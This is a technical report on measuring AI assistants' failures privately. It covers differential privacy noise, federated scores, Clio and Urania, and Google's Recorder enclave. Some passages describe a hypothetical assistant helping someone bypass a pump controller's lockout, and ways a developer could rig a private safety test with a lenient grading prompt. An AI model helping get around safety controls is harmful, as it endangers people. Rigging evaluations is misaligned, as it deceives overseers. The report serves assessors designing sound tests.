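Writing summaries from keywords lost few topics by itself, since the version without noise still found 91% of them. Most of the loss came from noise in the clustering step, which left about 3,700 clusters at the weakest setting and 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but small groups are the most likely to disappear. This should concern an assessor because a rare, dangerous failure would appear as a small group.

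Language models that compared the two sets of summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries were more useful. Both systems averaged below 1.4 on a separate five-point scale. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

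To measure leakage, Liu and colleagues ran each system on 100 invented conversations, including one sensitive medical conversation in half of the runs. They then tried to tell from the summaries which runs had included it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With 200 runs, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The attack was also too simple to reveal much about either system, since a determined attacker later extracted diseases from a fuller copy of Clio. When a privacy test finds almost no leakage, an assessor should therefore ask how strong the attack was.

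CLIOPATRA is a tougher test of Urania. With Claude and an epsilon of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, down from 100% against Clio. At an epsilon of 50, they were right 65% of the time with Claude and still 100% with Qwen. Both settings give very weak privacy by the usual standards, so a formal guarantee with a large enough epsilon may protect nobody. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both the attack and Urania, so the main criticism of Clio and the main alternative to it come partly from a competitor.

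### Where practice has moved

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives up some of Clio's open-ended exploration in exchange for more accurate answers. It starts with the questions analysts want answered and works out which attributes those questions need. It then sorts conversations into a tree of categories and publishes a synthetic table whose statistics resemble the real ones, with a differential privacy guarantee. On WildChat with an epsilon of 1, the table gave correct answers to 63% of test questions, compared with 45% for the best competing method and 6% for an adapted version of Urania.

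The comparison favors SHIP because Urania is designed to find topics nobody thought to ask about. Loosening the privacy guarantee didn't improve SHIP's accuracy (it was 59% at an epsilon of 10), which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from sorting conversations into categories, not from noise. SHIP failed on very narrow questions and lost long sequences of topics within a conversation. An assessor studying an AI agent might need those sequences to see how a series of harmless steps led to a dangerous one.

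Google has used Urania on real users' data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (November 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. They sorted these into about 800 clusters, dropped those with fewer than 50 conversations, and kept epsilon at or below 0.04, without reading any prompts. That epsilon limit gives a far stronger privacy guarantee than Urania's original tests did. The study shows that the method can produce readable results at a large scale.

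However, the privacy unit is one conversation, so for somebody with 500 such conversations in the sample, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to an epsilon of 20. The researchers also couldn't check the model's classifications against the conversations, and they describe their results as directional. Such results are good enough to learn that people design logos and restore old photos, but they wouldn't be precise enough to tell whether a failure rate is 1% or 2%.

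### What this means for capability reports

None of these systems tested dangerous capabilities, but a report on such a test would have the same problem. Suppose an assistant with access to stored notes helps someone bypass a safety control. The assessor would learn very little from "One failure, infrastructure category." A more detailed summary, such as "The assistant used a plant operator's notes on a particular pump controller to get around its lockout," would show what went wrong but may also identify the operator to anyone in the industry.

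Anthropic faced this tradeoff with Clio. For safety investigations, it turned off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and let a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also concede that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If adapted state stays on phones or in a customer's systems, nobody at the provider can trace a worrying summary back to an account.

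Tables of small subgroups can leak information even without any text. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining 1% must be one conversation in the category the system suppressed. Comparing totals from different tables can also expose one person. If a bank reports 12 failures among all 400 employees' assistants and 11 among the 399 outside the chief executive's office, the other failure must involve the assistant of the one person in that office.

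Planting also works against numerical totals. Even with secure aggregation, an attacker who controls 49 of 50 phones can subtract those 49 reports from the total to get the remaining phone's report. Apple's check that each device is genuine makes this more expensive, and adding noise to the published total can prevent it.

Free text is also a poor way to measure how often something happens. Anthropic warned its research partners that Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one, and that a summary might describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring rates and written summaries for understanding what the categories contain.

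An assessor could divide the work the same way, publishing noisy counts for a short list of failure types chosen before the test and asking individual users or tenants for permission to read particular cases. The list would need an "other" category for failures nobody expected. If that count rose, the assessor would know something new was going wrong, but would need a user's or tenant's permission to find out what it was.

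## Computing scores from private reports: what the noise hides

An assessor who receives noisy counts of failures needs to know how many failures the noise could hide. The assessor can work this out before the test starts, because the designers choose how much noise to add. Most other uncertainties in a federated test, such as how people who declined to take part differ from those who did, are hard to measure.

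### The guarantee and the noise

Differential privacy compares two datasets that are identical except for one privacy unit, which here is one instance unless stated otherwise. Call the datasets D and D′, and let M be the program that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

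With an epsilon of 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with one dataset as with the other. With an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with an epsilon of 5 it is about 148. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) uses a slightly looser version that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side, which lets the guarantee fail in rare cases.

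The usual way to meet the condition is the Laplace mechanism, which Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, summarize. The designers work out the most that one instance could change the result, which is the result's sensitivity. They then add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero, whose spread depends on the sensitivity and epsilon:

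**standard deviation of the noise = √2 × sensitivity / ε**

One instance can change a count of failing instances by at most 1, so Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 instances. In the earlier example of a published count of 409, the noise was −3 if the true count was 412 and −2 if it was 411. This noise is 2.7 times as likely to be −2 as −3, which is the largest factor the definition allows.

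The amount of noise depends heavily on the range of values each phone may report. If phones send the number of failures on a 20-question test, one phone can change the total by 20, and the standard deviation rises to 28. An assessor who only wants to know how many instances failed should therefore ask each phone for a single yes or no. Some quantities have no natural maximum, such as the number of risky actions an agent took last month, so each phone has to cap its report. A low cap keeps the noise small but hides extremes. With a cap of 20, an agent that took 500 risky actions looks the same as one that took 20. Google's system for its Recorder app tunes such limits automatically.

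### One hundred instances in a hundred thousand

Suppose 100,000 instances take a capability test and 100 of them exceed a threshold that worries the assessor. Each phone has a 1 or a 0 to report, and epsilon is 1. Where the noise is added affects what the assessor can learn. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) compares three arrangements.

Secure aggregation alone adds no noise, so the server learns that the total is exactly 100, and the total has no differential privacy guarantee.

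With distributed noise, each phone adds a tiny random amount to its report before secure aggregation. The amounts add up to the same noise that a trusted central server would add, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published total will be within 3 of the true figure about 95% of the time, so the assessor can be confident that roughly 100 instances crossed the threshold. If a fifth of the phones drop out, the noise loses a fifth of its variance, so the designers need to allow for some dropouts.

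With local noise, each phone randomizes its own answer and sends it directly, so users don't have to trust the server or the aggregation. In randomized response, the classic method, a phone with an epsilon of 1 sends its true answer with probability e / (1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. If no instance had crossed the threshold, the server would still receive about 26,894 false "yes" answers on average. With 100 instances over the threshold, it would receive about 26,940 "yes" answers in total. The difference is only 46, while chance typically moves the total by about 140.

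The server can correct for the lies by subtracting the expected number of false answers and rescaling. For n phones, the corrected estimate has this standard deviation:

**√(n × e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)**

With 100,000 phones and an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation of the estimated count is about 303 instances. If 100 instances had crossed the threshold, the estimate would usually fall between about −500 and 700, so the assessor couldn't tell whether 100 had crossed it or none had.

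More phones help, because the number of affected instances grows faster than the noise. If one instance in every thousand is affected, it would take about 8 million phones with local noise for the true count to be three standard deviations above zero. A larger epsilon also helps. With an epsilon of 5 and 100,000 phones, the standard deviation falls to 26, and the 100 affected instances can be detected. But each phone then reports its true answer 99.3% of the time, so a "yes" would raise the chance that a particular instance is over the threshold from 0.1% to about 13%, and its owner might reasonably object to that.

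### Building other scores from counts

Many common test scores need nothing more than counts. Suppose each phone has a safety filter that flags harmful answers, and a grader later decides which answers really were harmful. Each answer falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, or harmless and passed. From the four totals, the server can calculate:

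- **accuracy**, the share of all answers that the filter classified correctly
- **recall**, the share of harmful answers that it flagged
- **precision**, the share of its flags that were correct

Cormode and Markov show how the error in these scores shrinks as the number of phones grows, assuming that neither group of answers is rare. Using ten times as many phones cuts the error to about a tenth with distributed noise, but only to about a third with local noise.

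Filters often give an answer a score from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging it. To compare thresholds, the server needs the distribution of scores. Each phone can mark which bucket of a histogram its score falls in, using one histogram for harmful answers and another for harmless ones. Secure aggregation then adds up the marks in each bucket.

The server can estimate ROC-AUC, a popular measure of how well a filter separates the two groups, from the same two histograms. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Calculating it exactly would require comparing answers on different phones. Instead, the server counts the pairs in which the harmful answer falls in a higher bucket and assumes that half of the pairs sharing a bucket are in the right order.

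| Filter score | Harmless answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 |
| High | 1 | 6 |

There are 100 possible pairs. The three harmful answers in the middle bucket score higher than the six harmless ones in the low bucket, which makes 18 pairs. The six harmful answers in the high bucket score higher than nine harmless ones, which makes 54. In another 21 pairs, both answers are in the same bucket, so each pair counts as half, which adds 10.5. The estimate is therefore 82.5/100 = 0.825, and the true value must lie between 0.72 and 0.93. Narrower buckets shrink this range. With 50 buckets that hold equal numbers of answers, the error is at most 0.01 before any noise is added.

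In simulations on three synthetic datasets, where each simulated phone held one labeled example, Cormode and Markov found errors of about 0.001 with distributed noise and 0.005 with local noise. They consider an error of 0.005 small enough to show that a deployed model has got worse, but large enough to complicate a comparison of two similar models. Good accuracy required more than 10,000 phones with distributed noise and more than 100,000 with local noise. The gap between the two methods would be wider at the same epsilon, because the distributed version used an epsilon of 1 and the local version an epsilon of 5. By the formula for randomized response, local noise would be about 12 times as large with an epsilon of 1 as with an epsilon of 5.

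The datasets also had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but harmful answers are usually rare. The error in recall depends on the number of harmful answers, regardless of how many phones take part. If each phone contributes one answer and 100 answers are harmful, distributed noise with an epsilon of 1 adds an error of 1 to 1.4 percentage points to recall. If only five are harmful, the error is 20 points or more.

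Xu and Cormode extended the method to whole curves that show a model's performance at every threshold. With about 100 points per curve and an epsilon of 1 or less, the average gap between the estimated and true curves was often near 0.001 for the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of harmless answers flagged, and below 0.01 for the precision-recall curve. However, their guaranteed limit on the precision error gets looser as positives become rarer. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, the limit is roughly 1,000 times as loose as for a balanced dataset. The real error may be much smaller than this worst-case limit, but an assessor couldn't rely on the guarantee.

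Histograms can also correct a model's confidence scores, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On two of Cormode and Markov's three datasets, the original scores were off by 0.08 to 0.1 on average. The correction reduced this error to about 0.01 with distributed noise and 0.02 or more with local noise. On the third dataset, the correction made the scores worse under local noise. The method would help an estimate like Apple's, which relied on confidence scores, but it needs an answer key, which Apple lacked on users' phones.

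### Why some scores can't be averaged

For many scores, the server would get the wrong result by averaging values calculated on each phone. Suppose the filter on one phone raises a single flag, which is correct, and the filter on another raises 100 flags, of which 10 are correct. Precision is 100% on the first phone and 10% on the second, for an average of 55%. But 11 of the 101 flags were correct, so the pooled precision is 10.9%.

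Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so each phone's precision would have to be weighted by its number of flags. Federated testing software often weights participants by their number of test items instead. If both phones checked 1,000 answers, they would get equal weight and the average would still be 55%.

In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in simulations with four participants by comparing the usual weighted average with the score from pooling all the data. In an image recognition task where each participant had some kinds of image that nobody else had, one version of precision was off by as much as 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a solar power forecasting task, R², a measure of how much of the variation a model explains, was off by up to 0.26. The errors grew with the differences between participants. This is a risk for assessors because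 personalized assistants may differ a lot.

Only accuracy and a weighted form of recall were correct, and Stricker and colleagues show that the two are the same quantity in their setting. They propose that participants send the components of a score instead of the score itself. The server sums each component and then divides, which gives the same result as pooling the data. They add no privacy protection, but the method works well with secure aggregation because the server only needs sums.

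| What the assessor wants to know | What each phone sends |
|---|---|
| Average paired difference | Its own paired difference |
| Share of instances that memory made worse | 1 or 0 |
| Pooled precision | Number of correct flags and number of flags |
| Median paired difference (approximate) | A mark in one bucket of a histogram |
| Whether instances with more memories fail more often | Number of memories, failure (1 or 0), the two multiplied, and the number of memories squared |
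| Score of the worst instance | Nothing that a sum can combine |

The 55% figure is the filter's precision averaged across phones, whereas 10.9% is the chance that a randomly chosen flag is correct. A company could honestly report either, so an assessor needs to know which one it calculated. Adding noise can also influence the choice. When phones send averages with differential privacy, giving every phone equal weight is simplest because it limits how much a heavy user can change the result.

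### The limit on rare cases

An assessor of dangerous capabilities may care most about the worst instance. But differential privacy limits how reliably anyone can detect a single affected instance, whatever statistical method they use.

Suppose the assessor raises an alarm whenever the published result looks worrying. Let a₀ be the probability of an alarm when no instance is affected, a₁ the probability when one is, and so on. The definition of differential privacy applies to any set of results, including the set that triggers the alarm, so a₁ can be at most e^ε times a₀. It also applies to the results that don't trigger the alarm, which gives a second limit. Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, apply both limits each time the count goes up by one:

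**aₖ ≤ the smaller of e^ε × aₖ₋₁ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − aₖ₋₁)**

Suppose the assessor accepts a 5% false alarm rate and epsilon is 1. With one affected instance, the chance of an alarm is at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 14%. With two, it is at most 2.718 times that, or 37%. With three, multiplying by 2.718 again would exceed 100%, so the second limit applies and gives 77%. The table shows the highest possible chance of detection for several values of epsilon.

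| Affected instances | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 14% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 91% |
| 3 | 22% | 77% | 99% |
| 4 | 37% | 91% | over 99% |
| 5 | 61% | 97% | over 99% |

A quicker calculation treats three instances as a single unit with an epsilon of 3, which gives a limit of 95% instead of 77%. The 95% limit is correct but looser than necessary. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the step-by-step limit can't be improved in general. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), the limit for one record holds for every ε-differentially private method, and some methods have a lower limit.

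A simple noisy count comes close to the limit. With an epsilon of 1 and an alarm for any published count above 2.3, the false alarm rate is 5%. The chances of detecting one, two and three affected instances are 14%, 37% and 75% respectively. An assessor therefore has little to gain from a more elaborate test with the same privacy budget.

Because the number of phones doesn't appear in the formula, testing ten million phones instead of a thousand doesn't make a single dangerous instance any easier to detect, though it does give a much better estimate of a failure rate. If dozens of instances are affected, distributed noise will hardly ever hide them.

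All of this assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose it wrongly fails 1% of harmless instances. Among 100,000 instances, it would produce about 1,000 false failures, and that number would typically vary by about 31 by chance. Five dangerous instances would be too few to distinguish from this variation, even if the server added no noise. The privacy limit matters only once the test produces very few false failures.

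A gate on each phone, like the one Google proposed for its keyboard, avoids this limit because it publishes nothing. It would protect against an instance that is dangerous by accident, but a user who wanted the dangerous help would have good reason to disable it.

### Testing every month

Each new report on the same instances weakens the guarantee. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining reports, the epsilons add up. Twelve monthly reports with an epsilon of 1 come to 12 for the year. Since e^12 is about 163,000, the year's results could be up to about 163,000 times as likely if a particular person's instance is affected as if it isn't.

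Such a large factor is possible because noise averages out. If the true count stays the same all year, the average of the twelve published figures has a standard deviation of only 0.4 instances. Someone who knew every other instance's result could then guess the last one very accurately.

Tighter formulas for the total epsilon help little in this case. Kairouz and colleagues prove that, in general, the total can't be reduced below the sum of the individual epsilons without a larger δ. Their exact formula would lower the total from 12 to 10, but only with a δ of about 2%. Awan and Slavković recommend a δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data, or far below 0.001% for 100,000 people. The reduction is larger for many small reports. Daily reports with an epsilon of 0.1 each add up to a total of 36.5 over a year under basic composition, but an older formula that Kairouz and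 colleagues quote lowers this to about 14 with a δ of one in a million.

The assessor could instead set a yearly budget of 1 and give each month a twelfth of it. The monthly noise then has a standard deviation of 17 instances. If 100 instances are over the threshold in each of two months, the published figure might be 85 for the first and 120 for the second.

Another possibility is to divide the phones into twelve groups and test one group each month with an epsilon of 1, so that each phone reports only once a year. But a group would contain only about eight of the 100 affected instances, and scaling up from so few gives a monthly estimate with a standard deviation of about 37. Testing everyone with more noise is more accurate, although it uses more battery power.

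The budget also has to cover everything else that anyone publishes about the same instances. A histogram uses about as much of the budget as a single count, because each phone appears in only one bucket. Separate tables by age, region and phone model each include every phone, so their epsilons add up. If two assessors each use an epsilon of 1 on the same users, the combined guarantee for those users is an epsilon of 2. A company that promises an epsilon of 1 "per user per month" should therefore also say how many months it will keep testing and who else is publishing results.

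### Small populations

Noise in a count is the same size whether 32 instances or 10 million take part, so it matters much more in a small group. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in a published failure rate, in percentage points, with an epsilon of 1.

| Instances tested | Distributed noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.4 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.30 |
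| 10 million | 0.000014 | 0.030 |

The first row could describe a test of 32 tenants, the number of institutions in the brain tumor challenge. One failing tenant would raise the failure rate by 3.1 points, which is less than the typical noise. With monthly reports and a yearly budget of 1, the noise would reach 53 points, making the results worthless.

For company assistants, protecting each employee instead of each tenant may make more sense. In a bank with 400 employees' assistants, noise that hides one employee has a standard deviation of only 0.35 points. The assessor would then see the bank's overall failure rate, so the bank would have to agree to that. Getting such agreement is realistic with 32 named organizations, but much less so with millions of phone owners.

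### Choosing between models with noisy scores

Noise can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Kuo and colleagues, whose work on biased reporting is discussed earlier, tested this with small image and next-word prediction models on four public datasets. In their main experiments, they picked whichever of 16 training settings scored best on some of the simulated devices, then measured how well it performed on all the test devices.

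Without privacy noise, using too few devices raised the chosen model's median error rate by up to 8% on one image dataset and up to 2% on the others. About 100 devices were enough to choose a model nearly as well as with all of them.

Small samples of devices were more misleading when the devices had different kinds of data. When the researchers shuffled the test data so that every device had a similar mix, the same number of devices led to better choices. On two datasets, some settings produced models that were poor overall but made no mistakes on a few devices. A sample that happened to include those devices could make a bad model look excellent. Personalized assistants probably differ at least as much, since their memory varies as well as their data.

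Privacy noise did the most damage. With an epsilon of 1 and fewer than 1% of devices taking part, the chosen setting was about as good as one picked at random. With an epsilon of 0.1, the method often failed on the smallest dataset even when all 100 test devices took part.

Their formulas help explain why. If 100 devices report on 16 models and the server publishes all 16 average accuracies, it has to split the privacy budget among them. With a total epsilon of 1, the noise in each accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If the server publishes only the name of the best model, the noise used to choose it can have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. An assessor who only needs to know which of several versions is safest should therefore ask only for the name of that version.

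Noise degraded the results of sophisticated search methods more than those of simple ones. Two of the sophisticated methods save time by making many quick, rough comparisons and dropping weak candidates early. On each dataset, one of these two was the best of the four methods without noise but the worst with 1% of devices and an epsilon of 100, which is a very weak privacy guarantee.

The most practical alternative was to choose settings without using private data. Kuo and colleagues chose them on a public dataset, then used them to train a model on the devices' data. With a well-matched public dataset, this worked about as well as choosing on the devices without privacy noise. When noise was heavy, even a poorly matched dataset could work better than the devices' own data. For example, settings chosen on text from a programming forum worked better for handwriting recognition than settings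 chosen from noisy scores on the handwriting itself. Without much noise, though, a poorly matched dataset could be worse than choosing settings at random.

These experiments concerned training settings, not safety, and a good learning rate may carry over between datasets more easily than a safety result carries over between users. Still, a laboratory test with invented users, such as PS-Bench, has a similar advantage over a small federated test. When there are only a few dozen tenants and the privacy budget is strict, the laboratory test may be the better way to choose between two versions of an assistant, provided the invented memories are reasonably like the real ones.

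## Google Recorder: grading private data inside a sealed server

The noise calculations above assume that each phone already has a result to report, but sometimes producing one requires a person or a larger model to read private text. In October 2025, Google announced a system in which a language model reads private text inside an enclave and Google receives only noisy totals. Google uses it to study Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records, transcribes and summarizes speech.

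Google built the system for product research rather than safety tests, and the published results concern recordings, not an assistant's memories. The system is still relevant to assessors because its model can interpret free text that has no answer key.

### The path of one transcript

Recorder's developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders, notes to self or business meetings. Google first used the underlying technique in its Gboard keyboard, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced. For Recorder, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a process that works like this:

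1. The user turns on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Recorder then selects some of that user's transcripts.
2. The phone downloads an encryption key and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the upload and sets conditions such as the epsilon.
3. The phone checks that a public transparency log contains both the policy and the software of the key service, the program that issued the encryption key. If either is missing, the phone sends nothing.
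4. The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy so that nobody can swap it for another, and uploads the result to ordinary storage.
5. Later, a processing program in an enclave asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service, which runs in enclaves of its own, checks the program's attestation against the policy.
6. Gemma 3 4B, an openly available Google model with about 4 billion parameters, reads the transcript and assigns it a topic.
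7. The enclave counts the topics, adds noise and releases the totals. Google's published example has an epsilon of 1.

The log prevents Google from secretly giving one phone a looser policy than everyone else's. An independent nonprofit runs the log, according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024).

The key service also records how often each upload has contributed to a result and enforces a limit. Without a limit, Google could average out the noise by repeating the same count. The service keeps this record in memory with the decryption keys, so restarting it to erase the record would also make the uploads unreadable. If the policy allows each upload to count only once, the limit also prevents a developer from rerunning a test on the same uploads until the score looks good, though the developer could try again on new ones.

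The keys expire after a set time, but outsiders can't verify that they do, because an enclave has no trustworthy clock. Google's design instead discourages the operator from tampering with the clock. Phones would stop uploading if the operator set it far back, because new keys would look expired, or far forward, because they would look not yet valid.

Gemma processes one transcript at a time, and the software resets it between transcripts. Otherwise, text from one transcript could influence the labels on thousands of later ones, and noise large enough to hide one upload wouldn't hide that influence.

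### Limits on what one upload can add

Suppose a long recording touches on five topics. If each upload may count toward five topics, Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 must have a standard deviation of about 7 in every total. Limiting each upload to two topics reduces the standard deviation to 2.8, but the recording counts toward only two of its five topics. The system can also limit how much an upload adds to any one category and to all categories together.

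Such limits are hard to choose when nobody may look at the data, so Google's system can choose them itself. It randomly sets aside a small share of the uploads and estimates the 83rd percentile in that group. For topics, this is a number that about 83% of uploads don't exceed. The system then applies this limit to the remaining uploads and counts them. Because no upload is in both groups, the two steps together stay within the stated epsilon.

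Cheu and colleagues chose the 83rd percentile because it kept the required sample small for a single limit. They size the sample so that the estimate has a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. Their formulas imply that this takes about 5,000 uploads with an epsilon of 1. That is only 5% of a batch of 100,000, but a bank with 400 employees would have to choose its limits by hand.

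An attack in the same paper shows why the percentile itself needs noise. The attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload counts toward one topic or also toward a second, embarrassing one, so they add 82 fake uploads with one topic and 17 with two. When the system sorts all 100 uploads by number of topics, Alice's number is always the 83rd, so an exact 83rd percentile would reveal whether her upload counts toward the second topic.

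Automatic limits would work badly for rare failures. Suppose each upload reports a number of failures and 95% report none. The estimated limit would almost certainly be 0.1, the lowest value the software can return, so an assistant with 20 failures would add only 0.1 to the total. The system shows analysts the limits it chose and accepts limits set by hand, so an assessor could notice and correct this.

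Rare categories need similar care. If the analyst lists the categories in advance, the system can publish a noisy count for each. If the model invents the labels, the system has to suppress the rare ones, because merely publishing an unusual label could expose somebody. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the example of a recording about an encounter with aliens, which the system wouldn't report. Suppressing rare labels could also hide a new and dangerous kind of failure, which is another reason to choose the list of failure types before the test.

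### One upload or one user

Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate privacy unit. Lagzdin and Ramage, writing about the same system in the same month, describe a user-level epsilon of 1. The two descriptions agree if each user contributes only one upload to the published result. If a user's phone contributes seven, that user's guarantee weakens to an epsilon of 7.

Google's software can prevent this because each phone logs its past contributions, and a task can limit the phone to one contribution in a given period. But Lagzdin and Ramage don't give Recorder's upload schedule, so their user-level claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The limit also applies to each phone separately, so someone with two phones could contribute twice.

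Cheu and colleagues warn that teams wanting a weekly guarantee for each user have to plan their upload schedule carefully. They were working on a more robust method, in which each encrypted upload carries an identifier that only the enclave can read. The enclave would use it to group one user's uploads before applying the limits. Until a company uses a method like this, an assessor who sees "user-level" in a report should ask how many times one person's phone could have uploaded data.

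### A model as grader

The deployed model sorts transcripts by topic, but Google has also proposed using a model to grade summaries. Lagzdin and Ramage write that a model in the enclave could assess the accuracy of the summaries Recorder produces on phones, which would be more realistic than testing on invented recordings. The phone would presumably upload each transcript with its summary for the model to compare.

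They describe this as something the system can do, but also list automatic rating among the analyses that future hardware support should make possible. Tandon still listed it as future work in June 2026, so Google appears not to have deployed the grader by then. Google's production systems ran Gemma 3 4B on ordinary processors and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs at a time. Speed and memory limits made models with more than 20 billion parameters hard to use, and Google planned to solve this by running them on specialized chips with similar protections.

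A bigger model would probably help, because grading a summary is harder than naming a topic. Noticing that a summary of a doctor's appointment left out the one important warning takes much more understanding than telling a reminder from a business meeting.

Neither paper reports how often Gemma's topic labels match a human's, although labeling errors could easily matter more than the noise added for privacy. If Gemma mislabels 5% of 100,000 transcripts, 5,000 are counted under the wrong topic. An assessor could estimate Gemma's error rate by comparing its labels with people's on recordings from volunteers, but those recordings may be tidier than users' own.

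The same arrangement could measure the effect of memory, although Google hasn't proposed this. A phone could upload two answers to the same question, one written with the user's memories and one without, and the grader could score both without knowing which was which. The enclave would then publish only a noisy histogram of the differences between each pair's scores.

### What outsiders can check

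Google publishes the source code for the programs that enforce privacy. Anyone can build a program from this code, compute its fingerprint and look for it in the transparency log, even without a phone that takes part in the study. These steps let outsiders check some claims about a result but not others.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Only the listed programs could decrypt the uploads | Yes, if the enclaves work |
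| The program added the noise that the stated epsilon requires | Yes, if the enclaves work |
| No upload counted more often than the policy allows | Yes, if the enclaves work |
| The decryption keys expired on time | No |
| The model received the prompt that Google describes | No |
| The uploads came from real users | No |
| The result includes every eligible upload | No |

The access policy's most important omission for an assessor is the prompt. Google supplies both the prompt and the model's weights when the program runs, and the policy fixes neither. The policy also omits the contribution limits and any other processing of individual uploads before the count.

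This flexibility doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because, as Eichner and colleagues point out, differential privacy holds whatever each user's data contains. Secret code that processes each upload separately can change only that upload's contents, and the noise still hides the upload's effect on the total. The open source part of the system has to make sure that the secret code processes one user's data at a time and retains nothing afterwards. Lagzdin and Ramage present this flexibility as an advantage because developers can change their questions often without a new privacy review.

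The same freedom is a problem for a safety test. If a company's grading prompt ended with "if in doubt, answer pass", the failure rate might fall by half. Every privacy check would still succeed, because those checks don't show whether the test was fair.

A newer Google system that Daly and colleagues describe could close part of this gap. Its access policy contains the full text of a Python program, which could include a test's questions and scoring rules. Anyone could then read them in the public log. But the program can also load material that isn't in the log, such as settings or private code for processing each user's data. Readers can see how the program uses this material, but not the material itself.

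Some assessors would need that secrecy, because publishing questions about dangerous capabilities could help people who want to cause harm or let a developer train its model on them. As a compromise, the public program could include a fingerprint of the secret questions and run only questions that match it. An auditor who had seen the questions could then confirm which set the program had used. Attestable Audits, a separate proposal, more directly addresses how to prove which test ran on which model.

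Somebody also has to read the public program, because a weak program would pass attestation as readily as a strong one. Daly and colleagues, for example, illustrate the interface with a short program that isn't a real privacy mechanism. It adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total, which doesn't meet the strict definition of differential privacy. A published figure of 110 would prove that the true total was at least 100.

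Eichner and colleagues also describe a version in which phones require a second signature, rejecting any policy or key service that an independent auditor hasn't approved. Google's production system didn't use this option when they wrote the paper, but it would suit safety testing because an assessor could refuse to sign until the policy specified the test as well as the privacy rules.

### Fake uploads and side channels

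As in Urania, the noise protects each person even if an attacker plants fake data, but it doesn't keep the result accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real uploads show a failure, a rate of 5%. If someone adds 9,000 fake uploads that all pass, the published rate falls to about 0.5%, and each real user still has the full privacy guarantee.

The operator could also leave out some uploads. Outsiders can't verify the software that passes encrypted files to the enclaves. That software can't read the files, but the operator could use it to favor some sources, for instance by passing on only uploads from certain countries.

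Information can also escape through side channels, the visible traces of a computation such as its timing or memory use. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all Google employees, found two ways an insider could use side channels to get around the noise (*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, 2026).

In the first attack, several enclaves each count part of the data and send an encrypted table to a central enclave, which adds the noise. The insider can't read the table but can see its length. For example, suppose the insider plants uploads from Android users of five apps, including Reddit. The table is 190 bytes long if the target also uses Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if the target uses Reddit on an iPhone, because that adds a row. In a safety test, a table of failure types could also grow when one person's assistant failed in a new way.

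The second attack works because a program reserves more memory when its table fills up. The insider plants enough different entries to leave the table just short of full, then watches whether the target's upload makes it grow.

Google has fixed the first problem by padding each message with a random amount of extra data. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose fixing the second by making the table grow at slightly random times. They list four more side channels as open research, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory. These findings do not show that anyone has spied on Recorder users. The attacks need inside access, but the main purpose of the enclaves was to remove the need to trust insiders.

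### Whether the data stays in place

The transcript leaves the phone, so this system doesn't keep data in place in the ordinary sense. Sending it still doesn't count as export, as long as neither Google nor an assessor can read the text. Daly and colleagues note that their group proposed a new definition of federated learning in 2024, based on whether people keep control of their data and of the programs that may use it, not on where the computing happens. That definition describes the goal fairly, but someone who hears that a test is "federated" may still assume that their data never leaves the phone, so a consent screen should say that it does.

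The difference matters most in a security breach. Someone who defeated the enclaves, which have known hardware weaknesses, might be able to read a whole batch of recordings, while a thief who breaks into one phone gets only one person's.

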